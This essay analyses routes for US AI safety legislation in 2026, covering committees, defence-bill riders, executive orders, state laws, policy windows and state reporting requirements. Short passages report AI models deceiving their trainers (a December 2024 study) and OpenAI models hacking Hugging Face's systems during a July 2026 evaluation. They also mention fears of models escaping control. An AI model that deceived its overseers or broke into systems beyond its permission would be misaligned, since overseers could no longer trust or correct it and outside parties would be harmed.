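In the autumn of 2026, Senate Democrats argued about whether AI needs its own committee. In late September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee, a temporary body for one subject (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper took up the idea in his November letter to the candidates for majority leader. He wrote that the committee would have the power and resources to help senators keep up with the technology and would keep a "constant spotlight" on it, while existing committees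 continued their work (Office of Senator Hickenlooper).

Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership, wanted a joint committee of both chambers because he said AI touches every standing committee in the Senate. He also proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, an expert advisory body that Congress stopped funding in 1995. He had told reporters that the Senate "moves like a glacier". Popli (2026) reports in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* that he wanted to change its procedures so that bills opposed by powerful companies could not stall indefinitely. Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that the leader had already spent months preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs.

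A new committee would have staff and hearing days devoted to AI, and advocates could brief one team instead of five. But it would not add floor time, and it might not be able to send bills to the floor. Select committees usually only investigate and advise unless the chamber grants them more power, and the chairs who would lose jurisdiction have good reason to resist that. In 2007 House Democrats created a select committee on global warming. It held hearings for four years but had no authority over legislation, and the Energy and Commerce Committee wrote the climate bill that the House passed in 2009.

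Schumer defeated Van Hollen for Senate majority leader on 1 December, a result that favours the chairs of the standing committees. A special committee may still come, since both men said they were ready to work together (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). In 2023, when he was last majority leader, Schumer convened a series of private forums with executives, researchers and civil society groups. These led to a bipartisan "roadmap" in 2024 but no comprehensive law. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run a group that campaigns on AI policy, objected at the time to the off-the-record format and call it a consequential mistake. It is doubtful that open hearings would have produced a bill, given how later public efforts went, but the forums took up most of a year in which both parties were unusually open to regulation.

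### Riders

Campaigners who can't get a place on the legislative calendar look for another route. Baumgartner and Jones described "venue shopping", or moving a question to a different set of decision-makers, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), and found that settled policies often broke down this way. The alternative nearest to ordinary legislation is the rider, a provision attached to a bill that must pass.

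Riders are more common than the count of 274 laws suggests. In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), the political scientists Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson compared the text of bills introduced between 1993 and 2014 with the text of enacted laws to find "hitchhikers", proposals that became law inside other bills. When these are counted, Congress looks more productive, and success is less concentrated among senior members and the majority party. More Senate bills became law by riding on a House bill than by passing on their own. Matching text can't show what a sponsor had to give up to get a provision included, or whether it would have been included without that sponsor. Still, a campaign that counts only separately enacted laws will underrate its chances.

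The most reliable vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Leaders always find floor time for it. In December 2020 Congress attached the National AI Initiative Act, which set up a federal programme to coordinate AI research. Trump vetoed the defence bill for unrelated reasons, and both chambers overrode him, the only time they did so in his first term. A rider on AI safety could therefore become law over a president's objections, unless it is so contentious that negotiators drop it first.

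The chip export controls proposed in 2026 show how a measure can be attached to the annual defence bill, and whose support it still needs. In July Senator Jim Banks, Republican of Indiana, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's draft of the bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a push to include three such measures aimed at China. By October the full House had passed its own defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two texts. Meanwhile, Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

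Adding a measure to the defence bill saves floor time, but it doesn't bypass the committee with jurisdiction over the subject. Export controls belong to Senate Banking, whose chairman, Tim Scott, first publicly backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills and needed only Scott's consent. The main bill would stop sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell processors and their equivalents for at least 18 months. Neither chamber has yet voted on the final text. A provision on frontier models would need the agreement of the Commerce chair. From January that will presumably be Maria Cantwell, who has opposed both a light-touch approach and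 a weak federal standard that would displace state laws.

Negotiators finish the defence bill in private and can drop provisions without a vote. In 2025 they dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, after Nvidia campaigned against it. The privacy and the deadline also attract opponents of regulation. Republican leaders tried to put a ban on state AI laws into that year's bill, and gave up only when too many members objected. A campaign that uses the defence bill therefore also has to watch for provisions that would block regulation.

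Spending bills also carry riders, which can forbid an agency to spend money on one purpose or require it to spend money on another, but normally last one fiscal year. The Hyde Amendment, which restricts federal funding of abortion, has survived since 1976 only because Congress renews it every year. CAISI's budget also depends on an annual vote.

### The 2023 and 2026 executive orders

A president can act without Congress by ordering federal agencies to use powers that earlier laws gave them. In October 2023, with no AI bill close to passing, Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Most of it instructed agencies to write guidance and study risks. Its requirements for companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Biden told the Commerce Department to require developers to report training runs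 above 10²⁶ operations, along with their security measures and the results of their safety tests.

The department used the Act to start collecting this information in early 2024, and in September it proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. It never finished the regulation. The Republican Party's platform had already promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so with one signature on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, ending the reporting rule after less than 15 months. Three days later he signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the goal, as R Street describes.

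Parts of the order's work survived. The Trump administration kept the testing office that Commerce had set up to help carry it out, but renamed it CAISI and gave it a mission more friendly to industry. It also kept the chief AI officers Biden had placed in each agency. State laws and the federal bills of 2026 adopted the 10²⁶ threshold. An executive order can leave behind staff and a model for legislation even after it is revoked, though the administration that issued it can't choose which parts will last.

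Trump's voluntary order of June 2026 asked for less. Companies can decline to share a model before release, so the order needed no special legal authority and provoked no fight with the industry, but it also gives officials nothing to enforce. Josh Hawley, the Republican who wants a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department, told Roll Call that the administration was doing some of this informally and that he would like to "put a little more process around it". The Associated Press reported that Trump also announced an accord at the end of September in which leading technology firms promised to police themselves.

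Agencies can go further when a statute already covers the subject. In November the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule to close a loophole in its chip controls. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. An interim final rule can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. Congress continued with its own chip provisions anyway. A department can withdraw its rule or grant exceptions whenever the president changes his mind, and a statute would limit both.

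### Did the Biden order hurt the chances of a law?

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that drafted its own model AI bill, argued in 2025 that the executive order requiring companies to report on their AI models had made further rules harder to pass. He said advocates should back only measures with sponsors in both parties, whereas an executive order comes from one president of one party. When legislators decline to act, he argued, going around them to the president makes them less willing to act later. He also thought the order achieved little, because a company could report that its model looked dangerous and then release it anyway, so the reports would protect people only if further rules followed.

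One person who debated this with Green-Lowe online thought the damage was worse than he did. In this view, safety advocates had taken technical proposals to whoever was in power, and the Biden administration's adoption of them was enough to create lasting opposition among Republicans, who had been neutral on the subject. Another doubted that the opposition was lasting, arguing that Republicans opposed whatever Biden supported, but weakly, and that some in Congress were already pursuing protection for AI whistleblowers. Green-Lowe largely accepted this second view, since the Republican staff he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting for the new administration's official position.

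The strongest defence of the order was that a weak measure now could be worth more than a strong one later, since many people in 2023 expected nothing from Congress for years and dangerous systems might come sooner. The same defender argued that reporting does some good even with no rule behind it, because a company that must tell the government about a model's faults has a reason to fix them first. Green-Lowe answered that advocates must accept a legislature's "no", however urgent the problem feels to them.

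Events since then fit the milder view of the harm better. Within 18 months of the repeal, Republicans were co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act, and Trump had signed a testing order of his own. Republican resistance in 2025 also had other sources. R Street describes a Congress preoccupied by then with competition from China, and an industry that had changed its mind. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged senators to regulate AI, and two years later he told them that requiring approval in advance would be "disastrous". Nobody can know what Republicans would have done without the order, but it probably lost its supporters a year or two of Republican goodwill. Its short duration was the more serious defect.

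### The states

States moved first because their legislatures have fewer places for a bill to stall. California, New York and Illinois each had a Democratic governor and Democratic majorities in both chambers when they passed their frontier AI laws, and none has a rule like the U.S. Senate's, which requires 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Deadlines also force decisions. California's governor has a few weeks to sign or veto a bill after the legislature passes it, and Newsom signed about 800 in 2025, nearly three times as many as Congress enacted in the previous two years. R Street counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of 2025, most of them in the states.

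A state law can have national effects because the largest developers want to sell in California and New York, and it is easier to write one safety framework than several. R Street objects to this, arguing that a state shouldn't regulate frontier models beyond its borders because the market for them is plainly interstate. States can require disclosure and audits and set rules for lawsuits, but they can't control exports, and they don't have the classified knowledge of weapons that some tests need.

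State laws may avoid the problem with Biden's order, even though only states run by Democrats have passed comprehensive frontier laws so far. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws, which suggests that many Republican senators will defend a state's right to regulate AI even when they'd oppose the same rule from Washington.

### Rating the routes

| Route | Speed | Strength | Durability | Partisan cost |
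|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate federal law | Slow, often several Congresses | Highest; can impose any of the demands | High, since repeal faces the same obstacles | Low, because 60 votes require both parties |
| Defence bill rider | One fixed deadline a year | High for security measures, though negotiators may narrow them | High unless the text has an expiry date | Low |
| Spending bill | Annual | Money and limits on agencies; few duties for companies | Usually one year | Low |
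| Executive order or agency rule | Weeks to months | Only what existing statutes allow | Until a president changes course | High in 2023, lower in 2026 |
| State law | One session | Disclosure, audits and liability; no export or classified powers | High within the state, but Congress can displace it | Moderate |

These ratings are judgments, and the partisan column is the least certain because it depends on who governs. A testing order from a Republican president probably makes it easier for Republican senators to support testing, whereas the same order from a Democrat would have made it harder.

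The fast routes produce the shortest-lived or narrowest results, so much depends on whether a campaign can turn a quick win into a statute. The compute threshold went from Biden's order through the state laws to the FRONTIER Act in under three years. Funding for CAISI could go into a spending bill while its sponsors try to make it permanent through the defence bill, which suits a national security body. Licensing has no obvious route except a law of its own, so it needs the most legislative attention of all the demands.

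The Armed Services committees usually write the defence bill between spring and midsummer, and this year the Senate's draft included Banks's chip measure by mid-July. A campaign that wants an AI provision in the bill written in 2027 needs to secure a sponsor on those committees and the consent of the chair with jurisdiction while Schumer's separate AI package is still in its early stages. If it waits to see whether that package fails, it will probably miss the defence bill too.

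## Policy windows: when to ask

The defence bill comes up every year, so a campaign can prepare for it months ahead. Other opportunities come without warning, and a demand that no committee would consider in spring may be under negotiation by autumn. The standard account of such opportunities is political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which is based on 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s.

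### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon wanted to explain why officials suddenly take up a subject after ignoring it for years. He concluded that three largely independent processes, which he called streams, run through government, and that large changes happen when they meet.

In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem that government ought to solve. They may notice it because a statistic worsens, an existing programme draws complaints, or a focusing event (a sudden and visible harm or shock) occurs. People put up with many bad conditions that nobody expects government to fix, so whether officials see a condition as a problem depends a good deal on how advocates describe it.

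In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, committee staffs, universities and think tanks work on proposals. Kingdon called this a "primeval soup", in which ideas combine and most are discarded. Those that remain tend to be technically workable, affordable and compatible with policymakers' values. Specialists may spend years getting colleagues used to an idea, a process Kingdon called softening up. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from organised groups, and changes in who holds office.

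Somebody still has to bring the three together. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" put time, money and reputation into a favoured proposal and attach it to whatever problem officials currently care about. Supporters of urban mass transit promoted it first as a way to reduce traffic jams, then air pollution, and later energy use, while the proposal hardly changed.

A policy window is the short period in which this is possible. Some windows are predictable, because budgets fall due, laws expire and new majorities take office on known dates. Others open after a disaster or a scandal. Windows close when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when they try and fail, when another event displaces the first, or when nobody has a workable proposal. A win can also help proposals in neighbouring fields, which Kingdon called spillover. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, reformers used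 the same arguments to get trucking and railways deregulated in 1980. If the chip controls in this year's defence bill pass, AI safety advocates could likewise argue that Congress has already accepted advanced AI as a security matter.

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applied the model to AI by examining 63 strategic documents that the US government published between 2016 and 2020. The events and statistics in them mostly concerned economic competition and geopolitics. Many documents mentioned ethics, but few made specific proposals about it, perhaps because ideas such as reducing inequality did not meet Kingdon's criterion of being acceptable to those in power. So when ChatGPT drew wide public attention to AI in late 2022, the federal government had published many general concerns but few worked-out measures.

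### Why many shocks change nothing

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland tested the idea of focusing events, which he defined as sudden, uncommon events that do harm, or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. He compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the response depended heavily on whether an organised group was ready to use the event, not just on the scale of the damage. After earthquakes, a community of scientists and engineers pressed for research and better building standards. Hurricanes were at least as destructive, but no comparable group formed around them, and they led mostly to relief money. After the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, Congress passed an oil spill law that had been stuck for more than a decade.

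Even an organised group can fail, as gun control advocates did after Newtown. In 2017 hackers took the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. Congress held hearings, and privacy groups had proposals, but the main result was a provision in a 2018 banking bill that let people freeze their credit files for free. Congress has still not passed a general federal privacy law.

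With AI, people also disagree about whether an event is a warning at all. Some safety researchers had expected proof that a model would deceive its trainers to be an obvious reason to stop. Anthropic published evidence of such behaviour in December 2024, and within days experts were arguing about whether it counted.

The main criticism of Kingdon's model is that windows are easiest to identify afterwards. An analyst can conclude that the streams met whenever a law passes, and can always find a missing stream when one fails. This gives little help to an advocate who must decide this month whether to use scarce goodwill. A usable forecast would specify the ask, the body that must act, the deadline and a probability that someone could later score. It would also need a base rate drawn from all comparable shocks, including those forgotten because nothing followed. Birkland's work is closer to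 this than Kingdon's because he started with the events and then looked for the laws.

### Having the text ready

A campaign can decide which proposals to have drafted before a policy window opens, even if nobody can predict when one will. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, is named after the economist's remark that the actions taken in a crisis "depend on the ideas that are lying around". According to the essay, congressional staff are easier to reach than outsiders think. They will meet almost anyone and often agree in principle, but then do nothing because they are waiting for a crisis to make the subject timely. If an advocate presses them for a radical measure before then, the advocate looks naive about how laws get made, and staff stop taking their suggestions seriously. The essay advises advocates to publish predictions, let weak opportunities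 pass, and have a binder of proposals ready for the right crisis.

Proposals need not match the crisis closely. Friedman's followers can cite the thalidomide scandal, which led to broader drug rules than the scandal required. Readers of the essay raised two good objections. The Trump administration has, without a crisis, made many changes once thought extreme. Every other interest group also has proposals ready, including groups that want the opposite.

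Jason Green-Lowe believes the AI safety movement has few policies ready for officials to adopt. In 2025 he listed eleven "orphaned policies", good ideas that nobody had drafted in a usable form. They included a requirement for AI developers to carry insurance, government monitoring of large computing clusters, and a crisis hotline between the United States and China. Advocates of insurance had never settled how much cover a developer should buy. Papers on monitoring described location trackers and remote shut-off features for chips, but Green-Lowe knew of none that estimated what these would cost or how long they would take to build. He blamed the shortage of drafted policies on the field having at least three researchers for every advocate.

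His own group learned why drafting matters by writing a model bill. Congressional staff kept asking which department would run the proposed new office. The group approached the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses what is now CAISI, and found that the institute did not want to enforce anything. The group concluded that the Commerce Department would have to create a new regulatory office. It could not have discovered the institute's reluctance by reading, and a campaign that makes such a discovery during a crisis will lose days it needs.

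The strongest evidence for preparation comes from past crises, and *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by the blogger gabsherm, describes three. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, drew on surveillance proposals that had lacked political support. The 2008 bank rescue began with a three-page Treasury proposal based on planning done months earlier. A federal commission published more than 80 cybersecurity recommendations nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack in December 2020, and a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks relied heavily on those recommendations.

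These cases are more complicated than they look. The House voted down the first version of the bank rescue, and the final act added oversight that Treasury's three-page proposal had left out. Treasury had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage assets, but then put much of it into bank shares. The cyber law took 15 months and passed as part of a spending bill, after a second attack had shut down a major fuel pipeline. All three cases ended in legislation, so we can't learn from them about prepared proposals that failed despite a crisis. As gabsherm points out, each proposal came from people already inside government. An outside group can draft a text, but it also needs government staff who know it well enough to call in the first week of a crisis.

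Such relationships take years, and governments lose interest in the meantime. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recommends preparing regulatory blueprints for the next rise in concern while also pursuing measures that serve a government's existing aims. Being better able to test models, for instance, helps an administration that cares mainly about industry or national security. Whittlestone insists that the overlap be genuine, since a campaign that disguises its purpose will lose credibility when officials notice.

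### Did advocates overspend in 2022–24?

The first AI policy window opened when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Biden issued his executive order on AI in October, and Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit in November. By then opponents were also organising, with money from IBM, Meta, Nvidia and others. Representative Ted Lieu, who had described himself in 2023 as "freaked out" by advanced models, said a year later that he was not convinced Congress needed to crack down on them. Newsom vetoed California's safety bill in September 2024, and Trump won the presidency in November. That December a House task force published a 273-page report on AI, which uses the word "catastrophic" once, in a footnote, according to the Center for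 AI Policy's *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* (2025).

That same month, Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that safety advocates had spent too much political capital on this window. He doubted that their efforts had made a comprehensive safety law much more likely by 2028. Later events have supported some of his four premises more than others.

Advocates had asked governments to regulate abilities that models did not yet have, such as helping with large cyberattacks or escaping their users' control. Such laws impose paperwork at once, while their benefits come later and voters may never notice them. That explains fairly well why the strong demands failed. But California and New York both passed frontier AI laws in 2025, before the most alarming incidents, once legislators had cut the demands down to disclosure. Mild demands evidently did not need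 visible harm to pass.

His second premise was that advocates had lost credibility. They described dire scenarios to justify strict rules, and officials remembered the scenarios but forgot the caveats. When research in 2024 suggested that AI gave little help in making biological weapons, the groups that had stressed this danger looked unreliable. Their warnings now look early rather than false. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help somebody build such a weapon, and OpenAI took a similar step in July. Audiences also kept listening. When a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that others had given many times, his words spread much further than theirs had (Lichtenberg 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Some Republican leaders do dismiss the warnings, but they also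 have political reasons to, and it is hard to trace their disbelief to anything advocates said in 2023.

Leicht also correctly predicted that the opponents who had united against the California bill would return faster and better organised. The push for a moratorium on state laws and the founding of Leading the Future both came within a year. With so much at stake, the companies would probably have organised against any serious proposal, so the early campaign may only have made them do it sooner. Opposition also turned out to be less fixed than he expected. OpenAI fought the California bill in 2024, but two years later it endorsed four California bills at once, including some it had previously declined to support. It said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

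Leicht's last premise, that building institutions would have been a better use of political capital than pursuing binding rules, has held up best. He meant the AI safety institutes, the government testing bodies that Britain and the United States set up in 2023. They met little opposition and developed expertise that both parties respected, and the American one, now CAISI, outlasted Biden's reporting rule. Still, gabsherm notes that the Trump administration let other expert bodies lapse and dissolved one that was in the middle of investigating cyberattacks. CAISI can test only what companies choose to submit, so it preserves knowledge between policy windows but can't replace binding rules.

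Leicht's argument is less persuasive, as he said himself, if AI becomes dangerous in a sudden jump with no large warning beforehand, because advocates would then have been right to treat 2023 as their only chance. So far there have been warnings, since Mythos and the incidents of 2026 alarmed officials without causing a catastrophe. A second window opened about 18 months after the first had closed, and on that evidence Leicht was right to expect another opportunity. But the time between a warning and a danger too large to manage may be shrinking, and surviving one jump is little evidence that the next will be survivable.

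### The window of 2026

The Trump administration began to change its mind first. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described officials who had sneered at AI safety a year earlier and were now reconsidering because of a new frontier model. Their response was cautious. Trump postponed an order on testing in May and signed a softer one on 2 June. The signed order cut the period for voluntary government review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The export controls on two of Anthropic's models came ten days later.

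On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, during an evaluation. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Reports of other hacks by AI agents followed. In early August the White House and the leading companies agreed a framework for reviewing new models, but Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

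On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years building advanced models, resigned from Anthropic. He said the companies racing to build more capable AI "are gambling with our lives" (Hajdari 2026). Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke out that week. OpenAI's chief of global affairs responded on 9 September with *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane 2026), which called for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection" and urged Congress to pass compulsory safety requirements before it adjourned. He wrote that the requirements should apply only to a handful of the best-funded developers, and that open models behind the frontier should be exempt.

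OpenAI had an interest in federal rules it could live with, so Lehane had an incentive to call the window open, but others also saw an opportunity. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating a bill that senators might introduce within a week. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites sources who said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the negotiators' motivation.

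The proposals under discussion show how much the window had changed the debate. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models, and the draft would have overridden state AI laws. A year earlier, Republican leaders had been trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. Now two of them were in talks that included one of the strongest demands on any safety group's list, with preemption as part of the deal.

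The talks then ran out of time. On 14 September Trump called the danger a hoax, and the next day Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that companies could regulate themselves. Johnson had also signalled that the House would not act before it left for a six-week recess. By 16 September, only a week after Lehane's post, the window before the midterms was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent to a narrow bill requiring a kill switch that the companies would control. He thought a broader AI bill was impossible before the election and unlikely after it. On 29 September Cruz told Everett and Gold that there was still no bipartisan agreement, and that the committee could not take up a bill until the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress.

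On that same day, Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed the voluntary accord. It includes independent audits and protections against models gaining access to systems they should not reach, and Trump planned a ten-member board to oversee safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The signatories called the accord "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). In Kingdon's terms, an accord like this can help close a window, because it lets officials feel they have acted. It might also give Congress something to build on. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, had told Roll Call that industry should start by regulating itself and that Congress could then write some of its rules into law.

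| Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Trump's testing order, June | Signed; voluntary |
| White House review framework, August | Agreed with companies; text still secret in September |
| Accord with AI companies, September | Signed; voluntary |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, on outside assessors and AI auditors | Signed, according to LaCasse |
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill | Stalled over its contents; not law |
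| FRONTIER Act, Kill Switch Act, Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Introduced; not law |
| Kennedy's company-run kill switch | Not law |

Federal action was therefore limited to measures that Trump could adopt without Congress and that companies could accept voluntarily. The binding measures came from California, and they are slow to take effect. For example, the state has until 2029 to set up its register of AI auditors.

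This record does not fit the preparation argument well. The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act had been in print since July, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill for longer, so proposals were available, but political agreement was missing. Semafor reported that Hawley and other Republican populists did not want to give AI companies anything that looked like a win, and many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more control over the result. The prospect of a predictable window in January made Democrats less willing to use the unpredictable one in September. Waiting partly worked, because they won both chambers.

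September may also not have been a window at all, since the president and the Speaker were opposed throughout, or it may have been one that closed before anyone could use it. Kingdon's model allows both readings, which is the hindsight problem again. I lean towards the first for any federal statute that needed Trump's signature.

### What a window does to a ranking

A window raises the chances of strong asks proportionally more than those of weak ones, partly because weak asks start with better chances. A measure with an even chance in an ordinary year can at most double it, while one with a 2 percent chance can rise tenfold, although at 20 percent it will still usually fail. Weak asks can also wait more easily. A campaign can request more money for CAISI in any year's budget, whereas a power to block models may have a realistic chance for only a few weeks in several years. Strong asks should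 therefore move up the list while a window is open and back down when it closes.

The hard part is knowing whether a window is open for the particular body that has to act. Public alarm was the same in Washington and Sacramento in September 2026, but only Sacramento had leaders willing to sign something binding. A campaign could have checked this by asking whether the executive would sign, whether the leaders of each chamber would schedule a vote, and whether the sponsors agreed on a text. For a federal law, the answers in mid-September were no, no and not yet. Using up goodwill then to get a floor vote on emergency authority would probably have achieved little, while a push in California could still succeed.

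Shocks sometimes change those answers. Solender points out that the last run of large bipartisan laws, on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Trump moved from hostility towards AI safety to a testing order within months of Mythos. An incident with identifiable victims might move him further, and senators would then turn to whichever emergency power was most readily available.

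A policy window also helps opponents, because negotiators working in a hurry have less time to notice what a preemption clause, such as the one in the September draft, removes. ARI and its allies cited the summer's incidents to support their list of minimum demands, which included protection for stronger state laws. When a window opens, guarding against bad provisions should move up the ranking along with the strong asks.

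The next predictable window opens on 3 January, when Democrats take over the committees. Maria Cantwell, the likely Commerce chair, published principles in October that give the federal government a part in testing models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The headline of Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) suggests that her party wants to go beyond chip controls. Democrats will schedule the hearings and draft the bills, but the same president will decide whether to sign them, so compulsory testing, which some Republicans already support, has better prospects in January than licensing does.

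Advocates could use the weeks before then to settle which department should be in charge, a question congressional staff kept asking Green-Lowe's group. The rival bills variously choose Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy. Trahan has said she wants AI safety in Commerce, where the public can see it, and not inside the national security apparatus. The sponsors can choose among the three without floor time, and they will find it much easier to do so before the next incident than in the week after it.

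## Reporting and evaluations: what they cost and what they buy

Whichever department Congress chooses would first need to collect reports from AI developers and check their accuracy. Reporting and outside testing also have the best chance of passing in 2027. Three states have already enacted reporting laws, one of which requires audits, and federal versions have sponsors in both parties. A campaign would need much less political capital to win these demands than to win licensing. How much they achieve depends on details, such as the definition of an incident, that sponsors often trade away in the last weeks of a negotiation.

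### Who has to report

Lawmakers need a rule that covers only the few companies training the most capable models. Most have based it on the amount of computation used in training, because a developer can estimate that in advance, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Under the California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by training a model in stages. Heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

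The European Union's main threshold is ten times lower than the American one. According to CSIS, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²³ operations have basic documentation and copyright duties. At 10²⁵, they must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it against theft. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had estimates for three models above 10²⁶ operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. By these estimates, the European threshold covered roughly six times as many models as the American one. Both counts are probably low, because Epoch can include only models whose training computation it can estimate, and companies often publish little about it.

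A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models cross it, and officials receive reports on systems that nobody is worried about. Better training methods also give smaller models abilities that once needed far more computation, so dangerous models may stay below the threshold. The second problem is worse for safety. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model, and New York's legislators responded by extending their bill to models trained by distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. They later dropped the clause. CSIS points out that it would have missed small, powerful models made by any other technique.

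It therefore matters who can change the threshold. The EU's AI Office can designate a model below the 10²⁵-operation threshold as risky enough to face the full duties. An early version of California's bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the sponsors gave this up. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature has to pass a new law to adopt them. If a campaign can win either a better starting threshold or a power to update it, but not both, it should choose the power to update it.

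None of the three state laws requires a developer to announce a training run. The threshold determines which developers are covered, and a company publishes its report when it releases the model. It does not have to disclose how much computation it used. In the EU, by contrast, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations or learning that it will. Biden's executive order, since revoked, had a similar rule. The closest state equivalent is a summary, normally quarterly, of the risks from models that a large developer uses internally, which may include unreleased models.

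### What the three states require

The laws share the same core requirements. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it handles risks from internal use. It must follow that framework, review it yearly, and publish a reason for any important change within 30 days. With each new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how much outsiders were involved in them. It may redact trade secrets and security details. Only the state attorney general can sue for violations.

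| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
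| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration and fees for large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three cut the deadline to 24 hours if an incident might be about to kill or seriously injure someone.

New York's law started out stronger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on amendments with the legislature. These cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The bill that the legislature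 passed had also required "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risk. Peter Salib's *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (June 2025) defended the bill on that basis, noting that companies would choose the safeguards themselves. The amended law holds companies to their own frameworks instead.

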